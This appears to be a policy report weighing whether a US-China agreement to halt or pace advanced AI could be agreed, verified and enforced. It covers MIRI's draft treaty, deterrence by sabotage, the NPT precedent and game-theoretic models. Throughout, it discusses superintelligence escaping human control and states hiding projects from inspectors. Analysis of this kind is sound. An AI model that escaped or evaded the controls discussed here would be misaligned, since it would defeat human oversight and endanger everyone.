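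But a penalty deters cheating only if the target believes that it depends on the target's conduct. American chip policy has recently depended on other things. In December 2025 the Trump administration ended its policy of refusing almost all sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. It later imposed a 25 per cent tariff and capped shipments at half of domestic sales (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). The November 2026 rule then tightened access, partly to calm an outcry over alleged espionage involving Nvidia, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. China's conduct on AI safety played no evident part in either decision. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that keeping a treaty wouldn't secure access to chips and that breaking one might not lead to much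 tighter restrictions.

Washington also can't threaten a penalty that it already imposes. It could sell China some chips and threaten to stop if China broke the agreement, but those chips would shorten China's breakout time. China may not value the offer much either. Esposito and Sergi write that Beijing has reportedly allowed H200 purchases only in exceptional circumstances. But GZERO Media takes continued smuggling as a sign that China still depends on American chips.

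Sanctions through the United Nations would be no easier, since the United States and China can each veto them. So each would have to rely on its own economic power and any allies willing to help.

### Throttling for pacing

In the Lawfare article *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose using pressure to get an agreement in the first place. They start from the premise that China will not accept a deal to deliberately slow AI progress ("pacing") if it leaves China permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

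China could plausibly reject a deal that slowed both countries equally, because the current leader would keep its lead and Grieco's realism predicts that rivals will resist such a gap. Suppose China values an open race at 40 and a deal that keeps it second at 30, so it would refuse the deal. If throttling reduced the value of racing to 25, it would sign. This example assumes that enough pressure can outweigh China's objection to second place. If China would refuse permanent second place under any amount of pressure, the deal would also have to leave it a way to catch up.

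Pressure of this kind mainly makes an agreement more likely. For it to enforce the agreement too, the United States would have to lift the restrictions when China signed and reimpose them if China cheated. China would comply only if it expected the restrictions to return and to hurt it more than it gained by cheating.

The main objection is that China can retaliate. In 2025 Trump backed down from a trade war after what GZERO Media calls "massive – and effective" Chinese retaliation. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* adds that China has become less dependent on the American market and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. Beijing therefore has grounds to doubt that an American president would keep up the pressure for long.

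The political scientist Michael McFaul sees more leverage over China. His *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* argues that Xi needs foreign trade and investment to keep the economy growing, and that China depends more on the world economy than the United States depends on China. This suggests that restricting trade and investment would work much better if Europe and Japan joined in. McFaul also thinks economic ties give Beijing more to lose from aggression, so a country that cuts those ties now has less to threaten Beijing with later.

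### Deterrence by sabotage

None of these penalties would stop a fast breakout. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to turn to sabotage instead. They argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone or might lose control of it. Each would threaten to wreck the other's project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. States would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

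*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the deterrence argument into three steps: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China therefore sabotages American projects or threatens to, and the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. Someone who gives each step a 0.7 chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the whole sequence about a 0.34 chance.

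Threatening sabotage appeals to people who fear AI but doubt that rivals will sign a treaty, because it doesn't require the rivals' consent. Mark, who thinks inspection is fairly easy and Chinese consent very unlikely, is a natural supporter. Daniel has less reason to support it, since he doubts that anyone would detect a secret project. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium under threats of sabotage and high under an American national project. They rate the risk of war as high in either case. Under an internationally coordinated halt, they rate both risks as low.

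Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage can lead to agreements as well as substitute for them. They say wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to let others see that its projects are harmless.

Critics reply that nobody would know when to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter projects in which AI systems do AI research without human help, each generation building the next. MIRI's Abecassis notes that companies automate research gradually, so a rival could never identify exactly when they crossed that line. He also thinks the final stage could go too fast for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it lasting months to years. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states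 would struggle to reliably observe one another's progress.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. A treaty that already provided for inspections would avoid this problem.

A well-timed attack might also achieve too little. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, and that AI developers can restart training from a saved copy. If sabotage only delays a project, it may not deter a state that expects to dominate the world by finishing it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, 2025) add that a state loses its project whether it halts or is sabotaged,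 so it may as well continue.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the attempt costs 5. Even if sabotage works nine times in ten, trying is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, more than the zero the state gets from halting. To deter the state, sabotage would have to work more than 95 per cent of the time, or the saboteur would have to threaten further damage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that won't stop. That state must spend money protecting its project, and may choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack.

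The threat may not be believable either. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might accept some risk of American domination to avoid such a response. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better security could make deterrence dangerously unstable, because if projects became immune to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. But Barnett and Scher note that projects still need enough security to keep their models from terrorists, so states would have to secure them against criminals while leaving them vulnerable to rival states.

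Sabotage looks more promising as a way to enforce a treaty than as a substitute for one. Negotiators could agree in advance on what counts as a violation, and Abecassis suggests drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip-making or large concentrations of chips, which rivals can see. A state with years of warning could try milder measures before sabotage. However, a treaty that allowed China to attack American data centres would be hard to get through the Senate, so stronger enforcement might make agreement less likely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

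### The nuclear test case

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the longest-running attempt by states to enforce a limit on a technology this dangerous. When it took effect in 1970, five nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to pursue disarmament, while the other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

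North Korea is the clearest failure of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its declared plutonium didn't match their samples. The United States considered bombing its nuclear facilities in 1994 but accepted a deal to freeze them. That deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had 14 years' warning but no response they were willing to use, because an attack could have started a war that devastated Seoul, and China didn't want its neighbour to collapse.

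Enforcement of nuclear limits has partly failed in Iran. Its secret enrichment site became public in 2002, and sanctions later helped bring it to a 2015 agreement. The agreement lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States left in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying, and Iran then far exceeded the agreement's limits. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, before Iran had tested a weapon. Barnett and Scher want a halt on AI to be sturdier than the 2015 agreement, so that it could survive a change of government.

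Optimists infer that enforcement can be patchy and still work. Nine countries have the bomb, far fewer than the 20 Kennedy feared. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programmes under American pressure, and South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1991. Pessimists infer that a determined government can still build a bomb, and that stopping one may take bombing. They can add that many NPT members never wanted nuclear weapons or already had American protection. Kennedy was also arguing for a test ban, not estimating what would happen without the NPT, so the difference between 20 and nine doesn't show how much the treaty achieved.

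The nuclear comparison with AI is weakest on timing. North Korea took 14 years from the first serious evidence of cheating to its first nuclear test, whereas the illustrative cheater above needed 40 days. Bombs are also hard to produce in large numbers, because each needs scarce nuclear material, while a finished AI model can be copied wherever there are chips to run it.

The enforcing powers are different too. Under the NPT, strong states police weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together, and if the United States and China agreed on an AI limit, they could press other countries to accept it in a similar way. Ruth's 0.8 is fairly reasonable if she imagines a smaller country cheating, but much harder to defend if the cheater is the United States or China. In that case, the closest nuclear parallel is the five original nuclear powers' promise to disarm,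 which has no deadline and no penalty, and all five still have their weapons.

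## How does the belief divide people who agree on the stakes?

Ruth and Daniel are easy to compare because they differ in only one belief. Real people who call advanced AI potentially catastrophic usually disagree about several things at once. But many of them have published what they want governments to do, and readers can usually tell from these texts whether the writer expects a treaty to fail at agreement, verification or enforcement.

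### A treaty written out clause by clause

In November 2025 MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft of fifteen articles, each with a commentary. MIRI thinks developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe before one of them builds it, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is reason enough to stop. It wants the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people keep using the AI they already have.

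The central rule depends on how many calculations go into training a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

MIRI set the upper limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, which is above the limit, so nobody could lawfully train a model on that scale again. Developers could adapt older models, but with no more than 10²³ calculations.

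The draft would also require each country, within 120 days, to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a facility open to inspectors. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² calculations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unregistered cluster would be of little use to a cheater. An inspector who found 10,000 chips at an undeclared site wouldn't need to work out what they were for, because the site itself would be a violation.

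The most controversial rule would ban research that makes general AI models more capable. If algorithms kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that MIRI cites, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train now would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, below even the lower limit. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which MIRI thinks would be wrong even if it were possible. Governments would have to stop algorithms from improving to keep the limits meaningful. They would interview researchers, track where they work and place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and thinks governments could follow a good share of them.

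MIRI concedes that in mid-2025 neither government feared superintelligence enough to sign anything like this. It expects them to act if their leaders come to understand the danger, and it sketches a gradual route that begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state. The governments would later open secure channels, notify each other of large training runs, and test verification methods before banning anything.

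Some of the clauses would make signing harder. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment. This is one answer to the problem that leaders can't bind their successors, since a later president could leave only by giving up much of the country's AI industry. But for that reason a legislature might refuse to ratify the treaty, and a government determined to leave might ignore the clause.

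MIRI's draft puts thorough verification ahead of secrecy. Before any run above 10²², a developer would have to open its training code and data to the coalition's technical staff, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing. Daley recommended almost the opposite, monitoring that reveals little beyond whether a party is complying. All the methods in these runs would come from an approved list, so fewer secrets would be at risk than today. Even so, an American official who fears espionage would find the draft hard to sign, although compliance would be easy to verify.

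Enforcement would work differently for strong and weak states, because the treaty's executive council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed. Either could therefore block a surprise inspection on its own territory or a ruling that it had cheated. If one did cheat, the other would have to rely on an article that allows any party to take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The other parties would promise in advance not to retaliate against measured actions of this kind. The treaty would thus rely on the threat of sabotage to deter the United States and China from cheating, and both would have agreed to this by signing.

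Advance permission of this kind might persuade Ruth to raise her figure for enforcing a halt from 0.5 to 0.9. Her overall estimate would rise only from 0.06 to 0.10, because she thinks agreement is so unlikely.

MIRI admits that its plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks through inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It also admits that some of its mechanisms could help authoritarian governments. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it thinks a race to superintelligence would be much more dangerous.

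### A treaty that stops only what fails an audit

Eight months earlier, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a milder Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It also has a compute threshold, but crossing it would lead to audits rather than a ban. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and examine models during training. A developer could continue unless an institute found an unacceptable risk, in which case its government would have to make it pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used.

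This treaty requires much less of its members, which should make agreement more likely. Verification would be harder in one respect, because deciding whether a model is dangerous takes judgement, unlike counting calculations. Britain's institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Each institute might also be able to look inside only the models developed in its own country. Washington would then have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model, and Beijing would have to accept an American institute's verdict on an American one.

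Enforcement would fall to each member state, which would have to pause its own companies. A government that ignored a finding against it would face whatever penalty the others could improvise. Scholefield and colleagues see trade as one of the best ways to strengthen such a treaty. They describe an earlier proposal under which countries that met the standards would restrict trade in AI products with countries that didn't. If the United States and China both joined, a smaller country would lose a great deal by staying out, but the trade restrictions would do little to restrain the United States or China.

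The two treaties differ partly because their drafters hold different beliefs about the technology. MIRI argues that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so an audit might come after the model could already do harm. Scholefield and colleagues accept that audits are immature but think they can improve while a treaty is in force. The thresholds in their review of other proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference, though everyone proposing them wants an international agreement.

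They attribute the choice between binding and voluntary rules to "different perspectives on political realities", which is close to what this report calls perceived feasibility. They are cautious about those realities themselves, expecting that a treaty may need a shift in public opinion and that people may respond only after AI has done concrete harm. They therefore want governments to start collecting reports of AI incidents now, so that the evidence exists when voters ask for it.

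### Four scenarios and a missing fifth

In May 2025 Barnett and Scher compared four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI. In the first, states build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand, and later use it to halt the most advanced work. The second is an American national project. In the third, "light touch", private companies continue much as they do today. In the fourth, states hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher rated four dangers under each:

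| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Harmful lock-in means that the world gets stuck in a bad arrangement, such as a stable global dictatorship.

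Several of these ratings follow from beliefs about the technology. Barnett and Scher expect superintelligence to escape human control by default if someone builds it soon, so they rate that danger high wherever development continues quickly. They rate misuse as a high risk under the light touch because they think biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against, and because companies would probably release very capable models for anyone to download.

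Other ratings depend on how states would behave. War is unlikely under a halt only if the major powers join and stay in it. War is likely under a national project only if rivals would resist an American rush to build superintelligence instead of bargaining or giving in. Sabotage keeps AI development slow only if states can detect and reach one another's projects.

Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt but don't rate the difficulty, and their table has no row for a halt that governments attempt and fail to achieve. Daniel could accept all sixteen of their ratings and still back the national project, because he worries about a failed attempt. The off switch is partly a response to people like him. Governments could build it before they agreed on whether to use it, and Barnett and Scher think even people who doubt that AI will escape control should want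 one.

A national project has a feasibility problem of its own. Barnett and Scher list seven things it would have to do:

- keep its lead over other countries
- keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists
- avoid war
- overcome any limits of hardware or software
- avoid building AI that escapes control
- turn its lead into a decisive advantage
- prevent a power grab at home

If each of the seven had a 90% chance of going well, given success with the others, all seven would go well slightly less than half the time. People who judge a treaty's chances by multiplying probabilities in this way should judge the alternative the same way.

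### Winning first and negotiating afterwards

Barnett and Scher drew their national project partly from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly match human researchers by 2027 and that superintelligence might soon follow. He expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. Controlling systems much smarter than people was, in his view, an unsolved but solvable problem, and he warned that a very rapid advance could easily go wrong.

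He nevertheless called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that a lead of a few months might decide which country dominated the other. Each side would be tempted to break out of a treaty and would know that its rival was tempted too. He contrasted this with the later Cold War, when arms control left both sides with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building more gained little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be far less stable, because a small secret arsenal could be decisive. He thought a limit on AI would be unstable in the same way.

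Aschenbrenner's objection is mainly about enforcement. Inspections would satisfy him only if they gave more warning time than a cheater needed to break out. A state that expects its rival to break out successfully has little reason to sign an agreement. Daniel, by contrast, might change his mind if someone showed him a better way to find hidden data centres.

MIRI also worries about breakout. It considered a stricter treaty that would dismantle AI chips and chip factories, after which a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would largely meet Aschenbrenner's objection, but MIRI chose the permissive version, giving up some enforceability to make agreement more likely. Someone who cares most about breakout could reasonably think it chose wrongly.

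Aschenbrenner did want an agreement eventually. He proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for China accepting rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. China would have strong reasons to accept, since it would have no better option. But it would be relying on an American promise when nobody could make the United States keep it. This is Fearon's commitment problem in an extreme form, and it gives China a reason to resist before the United States gets that far ahead.

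Some later opponents of a treaty, such as Dodge and Hochberg, are harsher and doubt China's good faith as well as the inspectors. Dario Amodei, whose writing was the other source for Barnett and Scher's national project, has moved the opposite way and now supports managing the pace of AI development.

### A lead as a source of leverage

In May, Amodei's company, Anthropic, was still putting the American lead first. *2028* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI by 2028 and democracies set the rules. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and China uses its AI more effectively in its economy and armed forces.

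Anthropic fears that in the second future the Chinese Communist Party could automate repression, which until now has needed large numbers of police and censors. It also fears that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and that governments might hesitate to regulate because they worry about falling behind. To prevent this, Anthropic wants Washington to stop chip smuggling and close off Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. It also wants action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

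Anthropic also supports talks on AI safety with Chinese experts, and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Its doubt is therefore about whether China would agree to good terms while close behind. Anthropic did not discuss verifying a limit in the May text, but a month later, in *When AI builds itself*, it made verification a condition for slowing down. The two positions are compatible if the United States first extends its lead and then gives up some of it in a verified slowdown.

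A large lead would give Washington more to offer China and more to threaten it with. It might also make Washington less interested in an agreement, as President Trump's remark about brakes suggests. Grieco would expect China to resist a limit more if it froze a larger gap.

Delay also makes verification harder, because algorithms improve in the meantime. Suppose an American official puts the chance of agreement at 0.2 today and at 0.5 once the United States has a two-year lead. She expects that by then smaller hidden sites will have cut the chance of adequate verification from 0.7 to 0.3. If the chance of enforcement stays at 0.8, her overall estimate goes from 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.112 to 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.12, almost no improvement after two years of racing. The strategy works better if researchers improve verification while the lead grows.

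Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy, since it competes with the Chinese companies that the controls would hold back. This makes the text weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders privately believe about China, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Rules at home

Some proposals avoid the question by starting with domestic law. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), Dean Ball suggests that the US government should authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Companies would join voluntarily and in return get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. The scheme doesn't require an international agreement, so people can support it whether or not they think China would cooperate.

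Several parts of Scholefield and colleagues' treaty could also start as domestic rules. A government can already require cloud companies to identify their customers, or order security audits of developers, without any other country's agreement. If domestic rules went further and slowed companies down, American courts could enforce them now, but Chinese developers would be free to carry on. Domestic rules can therefore prepare for a treaty without testing whether one would work, but once they slow companies down, they no longer avoid the question of whether other countries would cooperate.

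### Building the tools before deciding

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories worried that companies would soon hand AI research over to AI systems, whose abilities might then advance faster than anyone could prepare for.

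The letter calls for the ability to slow down but leaves open whether to use it. Ruth could sign because she wants a treaty soon, and Daniel because he thinks nobody can verify one yet. That openness makes signatures easier to collect, but readers can infer little from the 1,300 names about how feasible the signatories think a limit would be.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assessed the letter in a report dated August 2026. It found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but weaker evidence about how much faster AI would then improve or how dangerous that would be. IFP doesn't think the situation justifies pacing yet, but it thinks governments should prepare, partly because frightened politicians might otherwise adopt crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

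Under IFP's narrow definition of "pacing," experts would first set thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed them would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers or making AI safer. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

A limit this selective is hard to verify, because inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from permitted work on the same chips. IFP notes that governments wanting a reliable agreement now would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. Without better tools, it warns, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". Ruth likewise rated a complete halt as slightly easier to verify than a declared threshold. So someone who doubts verification might think a complete halt is more feasible than a selective limit, even though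 the limit would be less of a burden on everyone.

IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology. IFP wants government and industry to form a consortium that would share test hardware and build a pilot data centre able to prove what its chips are doing. It also proposes a contest in which each team would get a small cluster, sign mock agreements with the other teams and protect those agreements with its own verification devices. Prizes would go to teams that cheated without getting caught and to teams that proved someone else had cheated. The results would give Daniel evidence about monitoring at known sites but not at hidden ones, which IFP leaves to intelligence agencies.

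IFP describes its aim as creating "option value" for cooperation with China. Research into whether a treaty is feasible is useful to someone if the answer could change what she does. Suppose she gives agreement 0.6 and enforcement 0.8 but does not know whether verification deserves 0.8 or 0.2. If she splits the difference at 0.5, her estimate is 0.24, which is below the 0.29 that Ruth and Daniel needed before a treaty was worth seeking, so she would back the national project. If research first showed that the figure for verification was 0.8, her estimate would be 0.384 and she would seek a treaty. If it showed 0.2, her estimate would be 0.096 and she would have lost only the cost of the research.

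IFP also wants to extend the American lead, which it estimates at about eight months. It estimates that export controls let the United States produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. The United States has access to only about ten times as much, because China buys some American chips, smuggles others and rents more abroad. Tighter controls and action against distillation might, in the best case, extend the lead to more than two years, giving the United States more bargaining power and time to deal with the risks.

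IFP's two aims may conflict. It wants American spies to target Chinese laboratory executives and researchers while American diplomats work with China on shared safety guidelines. The United States and the Soviet Union did both at once. But officials in Beijing who saw the controls tighten might conclude that Washington wanted dominance, and the option to cooperate would be useless if China lost interest in it.

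### Where each position meets resistance

The table covers positions that include a view on both the danger and a treaty. The "doubted step" is what each position's holders see as the main obstacle, though not always the only one.

| Actor | View of the stakes | Doubted step | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Extinction is likely on the present course | Agreement, until leaders understand the danger | A halt led by the United States and China |
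| Scholefield and colleagues | Some experts think extinction possible | Agreement, perhaps until AI does visible harm | Audits above a threshold and a pause for models that fail |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A rival's superintelligence could dominate everyone or escape control | Agreement, unless each side can stop violations | Deterrence by sabotage |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | AI could escape control, and so could a rival's lead | Enforcement, because breakout is too tempting | A national project, then a deal on American terms |
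| Anthropic, May 2026 | Automated repression and an unsafe race | Agreement, unless the United States is far ahead | A lead of 12 to 24 months, with safety talks |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Automated AI research could be dangerous | Verification, because the tools don't exist yet | International work on the tools for pacing |
| IFP | Serious risks, but uncertain | Verification, for now | Better verification, a longer lead and early talks |

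MIRI favours a treaty and Aschenbrenner favours keeping a lead over China, but both thought a treaty unlikely under the conditions in which they wrote. MIRI supports one anyway, largely because it expects nearly any race to end with AI out of control, whoever leads. Aschenbrenner valued a lead because it would give people time to solve the control problem, which he thought they probably could. Their disagreement is therefore at least as much about the technology as about China. Someone can support a treaty without thinking it likely to succeed.

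Anthropic and IFP are also hard to place at one point on the axis, because each expects feasibility to change and wants policy to change it. A survey asking whether a treaty is feasible could record them as sceptics today and advocates in three years, even if they hadn't changed their minds.

The feasibility axis does not predict support among people who think a treaty could work and fear it for that reason. Suppose Hannah gives MIRI's treaty a 0.8 chance of agreement, 0.9 for verification and 0.9 for enforcement, or about 0.65 overall. She is almost twice as confident as Ruth was about a much weaker treaty, but she opposes MIRI's. She objects to governments interviewing scientists about their work and tracking their jobs. She also dislikes MIRI's suggestion, in a footnote, that states might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Finally,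 she objects that the executive council could amend the treaty without a vote of the other members, so two governments, one of them a one-party state, would write the rules for everyone.

MIRI replies that the alternative is worse for liberty. It estimates that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. MIRI adds that the American government already restricts nuclear research and carries out extensive surveillance. It suggests keeping the new powers narrow, sharing control of them between countries and making their use public.

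This reply should persuade people who expect controllable superintelligence soon, though MIRI itself doesn't expect it to be controllable. It is less persuasive to Hannah if she thinks superintelligence is decades away, because she would be accepting the surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might not come in her lifetime. Better inspection technology might win Daniel over, but it would only make Hannah more worried, because it would help the system she fears to work.

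## Does growing danger make agreement look more feasible?

An accident that doubled Ruth and Daniel's fear of AI left them on opposite sides because their estimates of feasibility did not change. But the accident could also frighten leaders in Washington and Beijing into wanting a treaty. An agreement would then become more feasible as the danger grew, and Daniel might change sides even if no one had built a better inspection system.

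Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of MIRI, take this idea furthest. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody is close to being able to control superintelligence, so whoever built it would die along with everyone else. They think leaders who understood this would have no incentive to rush ahead and would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it. In their view, people who expect cheating are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance that AI brings them wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that it kills everyone. They accept that some government might take that bet.

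They point out that North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them, because its leaders don't want to die. The comparison with superintelligence is limited, because North Korea could build its bombs without dying and gained protection from owning them. A government would treat building superintelligence like firing a bomb only if it already accepted that nobody could control the result.

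### The assurance game

Suppose two governments are both frightened enough to prefer joint restraint to racing alone. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. This is an assurance game, which has the same structure as Jervis's stag hunt. A state that is sure its rival will hold back wants to hold back too, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it does best by racing whatever its rival does.

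Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3p, and racing is worth 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore at least as good when:

3p ≥ 1 + p, or p ≥ 0.5

If American officials put p, the chance that China holds back, at 0.4, they should race, because racing is worth 1.4 to them and holding back only 1.2. If Chinese officials make the same estimate about the United States, they race too. Each government then gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had held back, and each sees the other racing and concludes that it was right. If both had put p at 0.6, both would have held back and also concluded that they were right. Pessimism about cooperation can therefore make cooperation fail even when both governments want it.

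It is hard to tell from a rival's conduct how dangerous it thinks AI is. Richard Hanania asks, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, why a Chinese state so willing to use force against potential harms isn't already trying to slow AI research. Its leaders may not be afraid, or they may be afraid but not expect the United States to stop. They would build the same data centres in either case, so China's behaviour doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares.

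Each government also has to know that the other is frightened. If Washington were ready to hold back but Beijing thought there was a 40% chance of that, Beijing would race. Private briefings that alarmed both presidents might therefore change nothing, but a joint public statement of the same fears could change a lot.

Luisa Rodriguez describes the same problem among companies in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Even if every developer agreed that a slowdown would make AI safer, she says, none would want to go first, because its rivals would win over its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A government can solve this problem for companies by ordering all of them to slow down, but nobody can order all governments to do the same.

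The Substack newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, observes that people who know how hard global coordination is might not attempt it. It asks whether the United States could slow down alone, arguing that no other country can build a frontier model. If the United States would lose only part of its lead in a short slowdown, holding back while China races might be worth 0.5 instead of 0. The chance of Chinese restraint needed to justify holding back would then fall from a half to a third.

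Daniel reasonably objects that optimism is self-fulfilling only if the rival also prefers joint restraint to racing alone. If China would rather race alone, an American government that talked itself into trusting China would lose. He would want to know how frightened Chinese leaders are before relying on their fear.

### How much fear is enough?

Another invented example shows how fear turns one game into the other. If two states both hold back, each gets 6 from peace and the AI they already have. A state that races alone and keeps control of its AI gets 10, and its rival gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 5. Whenever anyone races, there is a chance c that AI escapes control, and then both states lose 20 instead. Racing alone is therefore worth:

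10 × (1 − c) − 20 × c

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races (c) | Value of racing alone | How likely the rival must be to hold back before holding back pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | No chance is high enough |
| 20% | 4 | 67% |
| 50% | −5 | 19% |
| 95% | −18.5 | 1% |

In the top row, a state gains more by racing alone than the 6 it gets from joint restraint, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent they are in an assurance game, but each must be two-thirds sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. At 95 per cent a state has almost nothing to lose by holding back, even if its rival races, because the rival's AI would almost certainly destroy it anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about leaders who believe that, but leaders who share Ruth and Daniel's estimate of one in five would still need a lot of reassurance.

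Yudkowsky and Soares rely on deterrence as well as fear. If one leader stayed in the top row, they think, an alliance of frightened powers could change that leader's incentives by making clear that it would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives. A penalty worth 3 would cut the value of racing alone from 8.5 to 5.5, just below the value of joint restraint. They would accept military force as a last resort and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Such an alliance might well deter a middling power, but it would struggle to deter an unconvinced leader of the United States or China.

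As AI becomes more capable, it becomes more dangerous, but winning the race also becomes more valuable. Suppose the value of winning triples to 30 while the chance of catastrophe rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Racing alone is now worth 5, and each state must be 88 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself, up from 67 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe had risen only to 40 per cent, racing alone would be worth 10, and each state would race whatever it expected the other to do. A leader can therefore become much more afraid of AI and yet less willing to agree to a limit.

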